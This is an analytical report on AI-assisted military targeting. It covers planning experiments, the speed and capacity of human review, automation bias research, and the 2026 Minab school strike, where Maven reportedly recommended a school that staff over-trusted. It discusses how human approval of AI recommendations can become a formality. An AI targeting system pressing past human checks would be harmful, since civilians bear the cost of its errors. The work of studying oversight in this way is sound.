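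DASH-3 is good evidence that software can beat tired people at applying unfamiliar written material quickly, but weaker evidence that it can beat an experienced crew at a familiar job. The simulation also couldn't fully model weather, which had caused errors in DASH-2, so staff announced airfield closures and delays themselves.

Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. If each step had an independent 97% chance of going right and nobody corrected any errors, about 67% of plans would be sound.

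The Air Force began linking steps in May 2026. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley (2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now do five or six in that time. This is one officer's impression, but it may be a better guide than the factor of 400 to what a working crew would gain. Ohlund was still analysing the data in July, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). A later sprint moved towards problems with no perfect answer, but Henley gives no accuracy figures for it in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*.

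### Seventy-two hours

The DASH crews were planning under time pressure, but planned air strikes still have to go through the much slower air tasking cycle, whose timetable dates from the Vietnam War. If a commander decides on Monday morning to bomb a missile store, the aircraft will normally take off on Thursday. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined each stage of the cycle to see where software could save time.

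| Stage | Hours before flying begins | Staff's work | Software's possible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72 to 60 | Turn the commander's aims into directions | Outside the study |
| Targets | 60 to 36 | Nominate and rank targets | Keep one current list for every headquarters |
| Weapons and allocation | 48 to 18 | Choose weapons; assign aircraft, crews and tankers | Gather the facts; draft the schedule |
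| Orders | 18 to 12 | Write the air tasking order and its supplements | Generate the documents for checking |

Work on targets is slow partly because each headquarters may keep its own copy of the target spreadsheet. If analysts discover that a missile store is now a grain warehouse and move it to the no-strike list, a planner using last night's copy may still send a bomber to strike it. A single shared list would save time and, as long as someone had entered the change, remove that danger.

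Planners then choose a weapon for each target. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can do this reliably, but it could immediately show planners which bombs, aircraft and crews are available, so they would not have to call each squadron.

Software would probably save the most time in allocation, the step that assigns aircraft to targets. A bomber needs a crew, a time slot, a tanker to refuel it and perhaps an escort, and planners must divide the available aircraft among hundreds of targets. Parcel companies such as FedEx and UPS solve a similar problem with scheduling algorithms, many of which use little or no machine learning. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could draft the schedule in minutes and planners could finish checking it in a few hours, compared with 12 to 18 hours now. Their estimate of the current time is based on a 2005 dissertation, but they found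 that the process has changed little since.

Faster scheduling would also make late changes possible. The target list closes 36 hours before flying starts, and after that a new target can disrupt the whole plan. Taking a bomber off one mission leaves its escort with nothing to protect and its tanker in the wrong place. In 2003 one of the two researchers watched General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq, grow frustrated at waiting days to hit targets his staff had already identified.

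The time saved at each stage can't be added together, because the stages overlap. This software also wouldn't shorten the 12 hours spent on guidance or the 12 hours between the order and the first flights, when units prepare their aircraft and plan their missions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the military to reconsider the 72-hour cycle but do not propose a new length.

They argue that the main obstacle is access to data, because suitable commercial software already exists. Suppose a target requires four long-range JASSM-ER missiles. The program finds a squadron with two suitable aircraft and two free pilots, but it has no data on whether those pilots are qualified to fire that missile, so somebody has to phone the squadron and ask. Such information is kept in local spreadsheets across the force, and the people who maintain them worry that outsiders will misread them or find mistakes.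 The Pentagon identified the problem in a review twenty years ago. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every part of the department to open up its data.

The study describes systems that nobody has built, so the gains it reports are predictions. But DASH-3 supports the point about data, since the winning company had put so much work into preparing its inputs. Pfaff and Hickey (2025) also stress clean, structured data in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies into Common Operating Picture*. A War on the Rocks account of planning exercises at the Marine Corps staff college describes a broader difficulty, which is that the tools help only if institutions change their procedures to fit them.

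Ammunition is a simpler case. If Maven lets artillery fire faster, the guns run out of shells sooner. Maven could forecast demand from the list of planned targets it already holds. But units report their remaining stocks separately, and those reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. The software could keep a draft resupply order ready for a commander to approve, but it would need reliable stock figures and a map of usable roads to avoid planning deliveries to the wrong guns.

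### Does better staff work make better strategy?

Someone first has to define an objective, *J(x)*, that measures how good a plan *x* is. All these tools then search for the plan with the highest *J(x)* within limits such as fuel and time. Faster computers and better models improve this search but do not determine what *J* should be.

If an enemy closes a strait with missiles, a military staff told to destroy as many launchers as possible can use software to find the best schedule of strikes. The strikes may destroy nine in ten launchers, but the strait stays closed if shipowners still won't risk the remaining launchers. A better objective would be to maximise the number of ships passing through each week. That might favour escorts, insurance guarantees or a deal with the enemy, none of which appears in a strike schedule. A government would still have to decide whether the strait is worth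 a war.

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) gives the American body count in Vietnam as an example of this mistake. Territory meant little in that war, so officials under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the figures to please their superiors, and even accurate figures would not have measured the enemy's will to continue. In a later survey, only 2% of American commanders thought the count was a useful measure.

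Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, finds the same weakness in COA-GPT. A score based on losses can favour a bloody frontal attack over a manoeuvre that makes the enemy withdraw, and it ignores civilians, public opinion and everything that happens after the battle. This is a fair warning against using such a score in war, but a less fair criticism of Goecks and Waytowich's experiment, which used the score to compare programs in a game.

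Good staff work can still improve strategy indirectly. A planner who learns in advance that the shells will run out may persuade the commander to aim for less. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention Napoleon's invasion of Russia as an example of disastrous command, and better supply estimates might have made him reconsider. Staff who spend less time on spreadsheets may spend more time asking what the campaign is for, or their superiors may ask them for more targets instead. The DASH judges assessed whether plans would work, and COA-GPT's score was based on unit counts, so neither experiment tested whether better planning leads to better aims.

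An officer can also ask a language model to criticise an objective or suggest a different one, and may well get a sensible answer. Researchers have tested how models behave when they make the decisions in simulated crises. But it is hard to train or test a model for good strategic judgement, because there have been so few wars.

### Too few wars

According to Gallitelli, the military analyst Christopher Lawrence used a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991 to study how force ratios, rates of advance and casualties relate to the outcome. That is very little data for training a machine learning model. COA-GPT's best-trained rival needed 112,000 practice battles to learn a single river crossing against a scripted enemy. If analysts recorded only ten yes-or-no facts about each battle, such as whether the attacker achieved surprise, there would be 1,024 possible combinations, which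 is more than the number of battles. A model would have to guess the outcomes of many of them from similar battles.

Strategy is even harder, because the outcome that matters is that of the whole war, which may contain hundreds of battles. Suppose historians find 20 wars in which a state bombed its enemy to force it to negotiate, and the bombing worked in 12. The success rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. Even this interval assumes the wars were alike and independent, but wars differ in weapons, terrain and politics, and governments study earlier wars before starting new ones.

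Past wars are a biased sample of disputes, because governments tend to fight when they expect to win, and the disputes they settle peacefully never enter a database of battles. Historians also disagree about who won some wars, so some labels in the training data are uncertain. Researchers cannot rerun a war such as Vietnam with a different strategy to see what would have happened.

Simulation can supply as many battles as a developer wants, but a model trained on them learns the simulator's rules, including its mistakes about the enemy. Goecks and Waytowich hope to replace their scripted defenders with opponents that pursue their own goals. This would help with tactics, but someone would still have to write the rules for how a government decides to surrender. Training a language model on more text does not solve the problem either, because even a thousand books about Vietnam describe only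 one war.

Gallitelli adds that lessons from past cases fail most badly when an enemy does something new, and cites Germany's mobile offensives from 1939 and Ukraine's resistance in February 2022. Many experts misjudged those too. People learn strategy from the same few wars as the models do, and often learn the wrong things, so the shortage of data doesn't prove that a general would choose better than a model. But developers who claim that a model would choose better have very little data to test that claim.

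## Does faster targeting leave people time to judge?

An officer with knowledge that a model lacks still needs time to apply it. Targeting software can give people more time to judge each target by taking over clerical work, or less time by proposing more targets than they can check. The outcome depends mostly on how commanders use the time saved, and armed forces publish very little about that.

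### The case for speed

Suppose a launcher comes out of its tunnel and needs 20 minutes to fire at a tanker and hide again. If the staff spend 15 of those minutes copying coordinates from one system to another, the approving officer has at most five left to ask whether the vehicle is really a launcher and whether anyone lives beside it. If software cuts the copying to two minutes, the officer has up to 18 minutes for those questions, so a faster staff can also be more careful.

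People did copy detections between the systems that Maven replaced. Stanley said in a video posted by Palantir in March 2026 that they had been "literally moving detections left and right", according to KTVZ, an Oregon television station. This copying did not help anyone judge a target.

Speed can also protect people near a target, because it leaves less time for things to change between the last look and the explosion. A drone picture of an empty street is good evidence for a few minutes, but three hours later a market may have opened there.

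Slow targeting also harms people, such as the tanker's crew or infantry under fire who are waiting for artillery. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led US Central Command, told the military news site Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection because it can go through data much faster than people can. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, calls for immediate policy attention to military autonomy but grants that there is a serious case for such autonomy, because faster decision cycles affect who wins an engagement.

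*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a study based partly on interviews with British officials and soldiers, reports a weaker argument, heard frequently, that NATO's enemies do not feel bound by legal and ethical rules, so safeguards that slow NATO down are an unacceptable risk. It is weaker because an army's duty to spare civilians doesn't lapse when its enemy breaks the rules. Checking also has a military use, since an enemy can set up false radio and radar emitters, and a staff that fires at every signal will waste scarce missiles on them.

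The good arguments for faster targeting all assume that people will use the saved time to judge. The officer with 13 extra minutes could use them to study the launcher or approve three more targets. Tollast and colleagues report several official ambitions that lean towards volume. One European general wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. Slides from a British Ministry of Defence industry day in March 2026 listed "automation by default, human by exception" as a strategic principle and set a goal for the number of targets in a given time. Policy staff at the ministry said they wanted to raise speed and capacity "while maintaining quality", but no one seems to have set a goal for review time.

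### 13,000 targets in 38 days

The US figure for the Iran war, 13,000 targets in 38 days, works out at about 342 a day, or one every four minutes or so. The opening was much faster. The number usually given for the first 24 hours is 1,000 targets, which is one every 86 seconds, and Tollast and colleagues cite reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, one every 48 seconds. (Strikes and targets are different units, since a large target may take several strikes.)

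The last column below shows how much human attention each target could have received. It is only an illustration, because nobody outside the US military knows how many people reviewed the targets. It assumes 20 people, the size of the Maven cell, each working a 12-hour shift, for a total of 14,400 minutes of labour a day.

| Tempo | Targets per day | One every | Labour per target, 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
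| Iran war, average | 342 | 4 min 13 s | 42 min |
| Iran war, first day | 1,000 | 86 s | 14 min |
| European general's ambition | 3,000 | 29 s | 5 min |

Everyone who handles the target has to share the fourteen minutes. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander split them equally, each gets less than five minutes.

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but each decision can take longer than that because many teams can work at once. The number of reviews in progress equals the rate at which targets arrive multiplied by the time each review takes. At about 42 targets an hour, if each review took two hours, some 83 would be under way at any time, which a large headquarters could manage.

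Staff had also done much of the work before the war began. Tollast and colleagues write that the scale of the strikes was possible only because the United States had gathered and organised decades of data. Deliberate targets may take days or weeks to prepare. Suppose that 800 of the first day's 1,000 targets had been prepared this way and needed only a five-minute check that nothing had changed. The imaginary cell would then have 52 minutes for each of the other 200.

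But five minutes is enough only if the target's file is accurate. The preliminary US finding on the school in Minab suggests how badly an old record can mislead. AI probably matters most for the 200 new targets, since Albergotti's sources say the military uses it mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Those targets have the least vetting and the shortest time limits. An average over all 13,000 targets hides this difference, as do most public arguments about the figure, on either side.

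If 20 people with Maven do the work of 2,000, fewer people are available to notice a mistake in a file. Nobody has published how many errors the larger staff caught.

### When targets arrive faster than people can check them

One reviewer who needs 15 minutes to check a target properly can check four an hour. If the software sends ten an hour, 72 targets will be waiting after a 12-hour shift.

The headquarters can let the surplus targets wait, but the launchers may drive away. It can discard the surplus, which loses the benefit of the software, or bring in more reviewers, if it has any. Or the reviewer can clear the backlog by spending six minutes on each target instead of 15. A commander will soon notice a backlog, a pile of discarded targets or a request for more staff, but can't tell from the screen that a reviewer has started to skim, because it shows an approval either way. This is the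 most convincing reason to expect that approval will become a formality, even if nobody has bad intentions.

Long wars increase the strain on the people who check targets. Harper reports that Stanley wants the Pentagon's supply chains ready for fights of 90, 120 or 180 days. At the average rate of the Iran war, a 180-day war would produce about 62,000 targets, and people would be checking them for the full six months.

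Armed forces can relieve the time pressure by letting more people approve strikes. During the counter-terrorism campaigns of the past two decades, ministers and senior officials became used to overseeing individual strikes, when a planned operation might take place once every few weeks. Tollast and colleagues expect that in a large war, authority over most strikes will have to pass to mid-level or even junior commanders. This would let a force make many more decisions in parallel, but the people making them would have less experience and a narrower view of the campaign.

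A force could instead remove the reviewer. Tollast and colleagues think a satellite could detect something, a drone could fly over and identify it with onboard software, and the drone could then send the coordinates straight to an artillery unit. The sequence could take seconds, with no person involved.

The speed at which AI recommends targets can be a problem even when the targets are lawful, as Shereshevsky (2026) points out in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. A staff that used to run out of targets after a week may never run out again. Officers weigh civilian harm against military advantage for one attack at a time, so each of 300 approvals a day could be defensible even if nobody considers the total civilian harm.

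### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with enough time may not use it to check the software's output. Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, as when an analyst overlooks a launcher because the software raised no alert, and errors of commission, as when an analyst approves a strike on a bus because the software labelled it a launcher.

People sometimes make the opposite error, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's output even though it is more reliable than their own judgement. Both kinds of error have cost lives. In 2003, American Patriot missiles killed three airmen from their own side in two accidents. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to faults in the system that tells friend from enemy, and partly to an established practice of leaving the missiles on their automated settings. In 1988,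 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

So officers need to trust the machine about as much as its reliability warrants, and telling them to distrust it isn't enough. Horowitz and Kahn studied who manages to do this.

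Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Japan and Sweden. The samples were nationally representative except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities. Respondents identified aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. This design can reveal both when people drop a correct answer because of bad advice and when they keep a wrong one despite good advice. Horowitz and Kahn registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to fit an explanation to the results afterwards.

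The results followed the predicted curve. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little tended to rely on it too much. Among those with the most, the bias levelled off. Reliance also varied with the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI, and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

If soldiers follow the same curve, a short introductory course could leave them worse off than no course at all. The number of Maven users doubled between January and September 2026, so about half of them then had less than nine months' experience of it. (Some of them may of course have known a lot about AI already.)

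The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because respondents committed to an answer before they saw any advice. On Maven, the coloured box is often already there when the analyst first looks at the map, so the analyst has no prior opinion to defend. The respondents also had no commander waiting, and no lives depended on their answers. Horowitz and Kahn did not set out to test time pressure, because they thought earlier research had already shown that it makes automation bias more likely.

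In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the civilians, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. This was hard to predict. Cadets might have deferred to machines more, because speed matters in their profession, or less, because West Point teaches all of them about AI and its limits and they expect to use it in combat.

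This result is encouraging and fits earlier surveys, cited by Kahn and colleagues, in which military respondents trusted AI in principle but were conservative about how to use it. But taking the survey was quite unlike working in a targeting cell. The cadets were students on a compulsory international relations course who volunteered for a little course credit, and 293 of the 529 invited by the course director did not finish. Half of those who finished took 12 minutes or less, so the results are a poor guide to how people judge late in a long shift. The civilians also answered at least about two years before the cadets, since the first paper on their survey dates from June 2023. Since then, young people everywhere have used chatbots a great deal and seen them make things up. That experience, rather than training at West Point, may explain some of the gap between the two groups. Kahn and colleagues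 say they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

Better software does not necessarily reduce automation bias and may make it worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The reason is that reviewers who rarely see a mistake get out of the habit of looking for one. If a tool is wrong once in a hundred times and a reviewer checks 50 of its recommendations a day, the reviewer will see about one mistake every two days.

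Armies may still be better off with a more accurate tool, because it can let fewer errors through even when its users hardly check it. In an invented example, an old tool gets 200 of 1,000 recommendations wrong, and its wary users catch 80% of the errors, so 40 get through. A new tool gets only 20 wrong, and its users relax and catch just 10%, so 18 get through. But the new tool's users stop only two errors instead of 160, so keeping errors low depends almost entirely on the tool being as accurate in the field as it was in the test. If the enemy changes its camouflage and the tool goes back to 200 errors, the relaxed users will let 180 of them through.

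A force in that position needs very good testing. Experts have warned that the Pentagon lacks the staff, facilities and procedures to independently verify rapidly changing AI systems, according to a short summary by the Royal Australian Air Force.

### How good does the check have to be?

In the earlier example of a detector that is right 95% of the time, it produced 950 true alerts and 4,950 false ones. Assume that reviewers then pass every true alert. If *c* is the share of false alerts they catch, the share of their approvals that are correct is

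950 / (950 + (1 − c) × 4,950)

| False alerts caught | False alerts approved | Total approved | Correct approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,950 | 5,900 | 16% |
| 50% | 2,475 | 3,425 | 28% |
| 80% | 990 | 1,940 | 49% |
| 98% | 99 | 1,049 | 91% |

If reviewers catch four out of five false alerts, about half of the targets they approve are still civilian. If haste or automation bias means they catch only half, nearly three quarters of the approvals are wrong. For nine in ten approvals to be correct, reviewers have to catch about 98% of the false alerts, and 20 people on 12-hour shifts would have less than two and a half minutes for each alert.

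Approval here means only that someone has agreed that a vehicle is military. Further steps come before a strike, and each may remove more errors. Real reviewers would also reject some true alerts, and stricter reviewers would reject more. Still, the example shows why the quality of human review matters so much when targets are rare among civilians.

### The hearing of September 2026

Witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times).

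The hearing appears to have been one announced by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, under its co-chairs, James McGovern and Chris Smith. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Institute for Innovative Governance, along with Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston. It includes "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions" among the concerns. The commission also entered +972 Magazine's article on Lavender into the record. The witness list includes no serving targeting officer or software company, so members presumably heard the critics' case more fully than the reply to it.

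Admiral Cooper said during the Iran war that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Newswav, a news aggregator. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the chain of decisions leading to a strike and AI that controls it.

Cooper and the witnesses can both be right. A person may press the button every time and still have no influence on what gets hit, if the recommendation would have gone through whoever was sitting there. To control the decision, a person needs enough information to spot a mistake, enough time to use it, and a commander who accepts a refusal. Deptula's distinction is sound, but software can go from supporting decisions to controlling them without any change to its code if its users stop checking its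 recommendations.

An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, adds that people may lose the skill they need to disagree with the machine. An analyst who has spent three years confirming boxes drawn by software may struggle to read an unmarked photograph. The article cites the reported treatment of Lavender's output as an example of operators deferring to a machine. Kahn and colleagues, however, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

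Outsiders are unlikely to settle that dispute. Tollast and colleagues note that there is little detailed public data on whether recent operations included adequate checks, and they hope that armed forces are examining the matter internally.

### Slowing the approval down

The simplest remedy is a minimum review time. The software could keep the approve button locked for, say, 15 minutes after an officer opens a file, so that skimming would save no time. But the officer could still spend those minutes on something else, and a launcher may be gone by then. Any workable rule would need an exception for urgent targets, and a headquarters in a hurry would label many of its targets urgent. Delay matters much less for deliberate targets, which by definition can wait. The staff time needed is moderate. Reviewing 1,000 targets for 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, or 21 people each working a 12-hour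 shift.

A rule about staffing would deal with the backlog more directly. If each target needs *m* minutes of labour and each person works 720 minutes a day, then

people needed = targets per day × m / 720

Suppose a force requires 30 minutes each from an analyst, a lawyer and a commander for every target, or 90 minutes in all. It would need 43 people at the average tempo of the Iran war, and 375 to reach the European general's 3,000 targets a day. By the same formula, a cell of 20 could approve 160 targets a day and would then have to stop. Commanders would dislike that limit, but to exceed it they would have to add people or argue openly for a lower *m*. Finding the people would be difficult because lawyers and experienced analysts take years to train, and the Pentagon has recently cut its civilian protection offices.

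Displaying uncertainty takes almost no time. A screen could show "launcher, 60%" instead of "launcher". Horowitz and Kahn found that people respond to descriptions of an adviser's competence, which suggests that such labels would change behaviour. An inflated label would presumably influence people as much as an accurate one. The percentage is useful only if about 60 of every 100 alerts with that label turn out to be launchers in the area where the staff are now working. Uncertainty is harder to show in a language model's summary, because fluent prose has no natural place for a percentage. In many cases the date of the last photograph might help a reviewer more than any score.

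A second reviewer can help a great deal if the review is independent. The reviewers who caught 80% of the false alerts still let 990 through. If colleagues who don't know the first verdict catch 80% of those, 198 remain, and the share of approvals that are correct rises from 49% to 83%. If the colleagues see the first approval and catch only half, the share rises to 66%. An officer working alone could get some of the same benefit by recording an opinion of the unmarked photograph before the software reveals its label, which is the order used in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment.

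Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill, introduced in July by Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs, that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years. Missile defence would be exempt, sensibly, because an incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond and has nobody on board. The rule addresses the right weakness, since a vision model's label and the photograph it came from are a single piece of evidence. But it would be awkward to apply, because once software sorts most of the imagery and summarises most of the reports, staff may struggle to tell which of their sources are free of AI. An out-of-date map drawn by hand would also satisfy the rule, though it could be wrong about the target.

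Training might help as much as any of these. Nadibaidze and colleagues recommend practical guidance and training so that people keep assessing the software critically, and the West Point results give that some support. Tollast and colleagues are scornful of a British planning principle under which legal, ethical and technical assurance "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". They reply that safeguards slow a process down, just as friction slows a moving object. They are right about any check that a person has to make during the battle. But a tool that has passed hard tests in peacetime may need fewer checks in war, so some assurance done early can make targeting faster later.

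These remedies are all meant to raise *c*, the share of mistakes that reviewers catch, and an army could measure *c* directly. Airports do something similar by inserting fake images of weapons into baggage screeners' X-ray pictures. A headquarters could add buses, clinics and farm lorries with false "launcher" labels to the queue and count how many its officers approve, first with 15 minutes for each and then with two. It should do this in an exercise, because someone might fire on a fake target in a live queue.

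## Why was the school in Minab struck, and what part did AI play?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. An out-of-date database entry seems to have done more to cause the strike than any AI model, though overconfidence in Maven may have helped the error go unnoticed. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so almost everything known about the decision comes from anonymous officials.

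### From naval base to school

The school building was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that show a wall appearing between the school and the compound sometime between 2013 and 2016. The school also got its own entrance. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that a playground and sports markings were visible years before the attack. Albergotti notes that Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings.

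The school did keep some ties to the Guard. The Associated Press (AP) reports in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, that more than 30 schools of the same name serve families close to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were the children of officers at the base next door and others were local children, but all were civilians.

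In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders, as The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains, drawing on the Los Angeles Times. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry in the database, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

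The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database, therefore still listed the school as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, used the agency's data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to a preliminary finding that the New York Times reported in March and Futurism relayed.

Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who say that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform on which staff develop targets, but does not name the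 platform.

### The morning of 28 February

It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40. When the news reached Minab, the teachers decided to send everyone home and started ringing parents. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing.

One father, who lived nearby, came for his ten-year-old son. He offered a lift to two relatives, aged six and seven, but they told him their own father was on the way. He heard the explosions ten minutes later.

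The exact time of the strike is uncertain. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that the provincial governor put it at around 10:45. Airwars (2026), the casualty record of a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war, cites a teacher who was standing in the schoolyard and said the first missile hit at around 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff had moved some of the children to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that area.

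Most accounts mention two missiles, but Iran's education ministry counted three, and AP could not confirm a number. The attack also hit the military compound. AP found damage to at least five buildings in all in satellite images, while Amnesty International (2026) counted 12 structures besides the school.

The United States has not directly accepted responsibility. Donald Trump first blamed Iran and said in the summer, "I don't think it was us." But footage showed a Tomahawk missile, which Iran is not known to have, and Israel has denied any part in the strike. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

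### How many people died

Outsiders could not check the toll at first. Iran had shut down the internet, and AFP's *What we know about the strike on an Iran school* (2026) explains that foreign reporters needed explicit permission to work outside Tehran. Many bodies were also unrecognisable, and an Iranian parliamentary spokesman said about 40% could not be identified at first.

In April, after DNA tests, the Minab prosecutor lowered the official death toll from 168 to 156. A United Nations fact-finding mission put the toll at 157 in September, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

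| Who counted | Deaths | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, March | 168 | Mostly children |
| American press reports, March | At least 175 | Includes scores of young children |
| Minab prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, 7 parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a fetus |
| Airwars, by October | 157 to 168 | 157 people identified by name, 123 of them children |
| UN mission, September | 157 | 123 children |

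The figures near 157 are the most reliable. Airwars found independent sources for 152 of the names on the prosecutor's list. The prosecutor's lower figure is also more credible because the Iranian government had a political reason to keep the higher number, 168. Its negotiators called themselves "Minab 168", and its footballers wore "#168" pins at the World Cup.

Cohen attributes a toll of 168 children and 14 adults to Iranian state media. The number of children is probably wrong, because 168 was the earlier total for everyone killed. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, although many reports describe the school as girls-only. The boys' classrooms were on the ground floor, below the girls'.

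### Human error or AI?

In March, officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike, according to Gizmodo. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who build target lists. They said the base would have been a deliberate target, and that analysts had either missed the school or failed to record it. Reviewers would have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If anything had seemed odd, they would normally have asked for a computer vision check, which compares old and new images of a site pixel by pixel. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone asked for one here.

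Defense One (2026) drew the opposite conclusion the same month, arguing that the strike showed Maven moving targeting faster than people could validate it.

In September, Bloomberg reported new evidence from officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. Chennamkulath summarises their account as a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. EconoTimes adds that the sites Maven recommended for attack on the first day included the school site, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. In October, Bloomberg reported that the unpublished report itself names overreliance on AI, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

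The accounts from March and September agree that the error began with an old record. They differ on what happened to the record afterwards, which Bloomberg's sources are better placed to know. Albergotti's sources spoke less than three weeks after the strike and mostly described what reviewers would normally do, while Bloomberg's knew what investigators had found after months of work. Still, Bloomberg's sources are anonymous too, and some officers may find it easier to admit trusting a program too much than ignoring a warning.

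The role of Claude, the language model inside Maven, is even less clear. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Maven and Claude together suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists. Both accounts may be right if Claude summarised documents while other parts of Maven ranked the sites.

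David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is very likely right, but that leaves open how carefully the person checked the recommendation.

The Pentagon's report could settle some of this. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, and Central Command has kept it since. CNN's sources say that only a handful of officers are allowed to see what the people involved told investigators, even though commanders who were still bombing Iran could have learned from it. They also say that nobody had ordered the usual final stage of damage assessment, in which intelligence analysts review all the imagery and other evidence on a strike. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that it was delayed by the need to examine failures going back years.

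In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to release the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had not announced a release date by late October and does not appear to have published anything since. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility within a month.

For now, the evidence for each step is uneven:

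| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A wall separated the school from the base by 2016 | Satellite images |
| American missiles hit the school | Footage of a Tomahawk, Amnesty International, the UN mission, Cooper's partial admission |
| An analyst noted the change in 2019 | Unnamed officials |
| Central Command relied on an old entry | Unnamed officials, in several news reports that agree |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | Unnamed sources, speaking to CNN |
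| Maven recommended the site and staff trusted it too much | Unnamed people involved in the inquiry, speaking to Bloomberg |

### Would it have happened without Maven?

The school could easily have been struck without Maven. As far as anyone has reported, the software did not create the false entry, and a planner working from a spreadsheet would have found the same label and coordinates. American forces have also made terrible mistakes without it. In October 2015, a year and a half before Project Maven began, they struck a medical facility in Afghanistan and killed at least 42 people (Crootof, 2026).

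If staff working by hand had prepared only 300 targets for the first day instead of 1,000, the base in Minab might not have been struck until the next morning. The classrooms would probably have been empty by then, because Iran closed its schools within an hour of the first bombs. This is speculation, and the base might still have been struck on the first day. Minab is only about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz, so planners may have wanted a naval base there near the top of any list.

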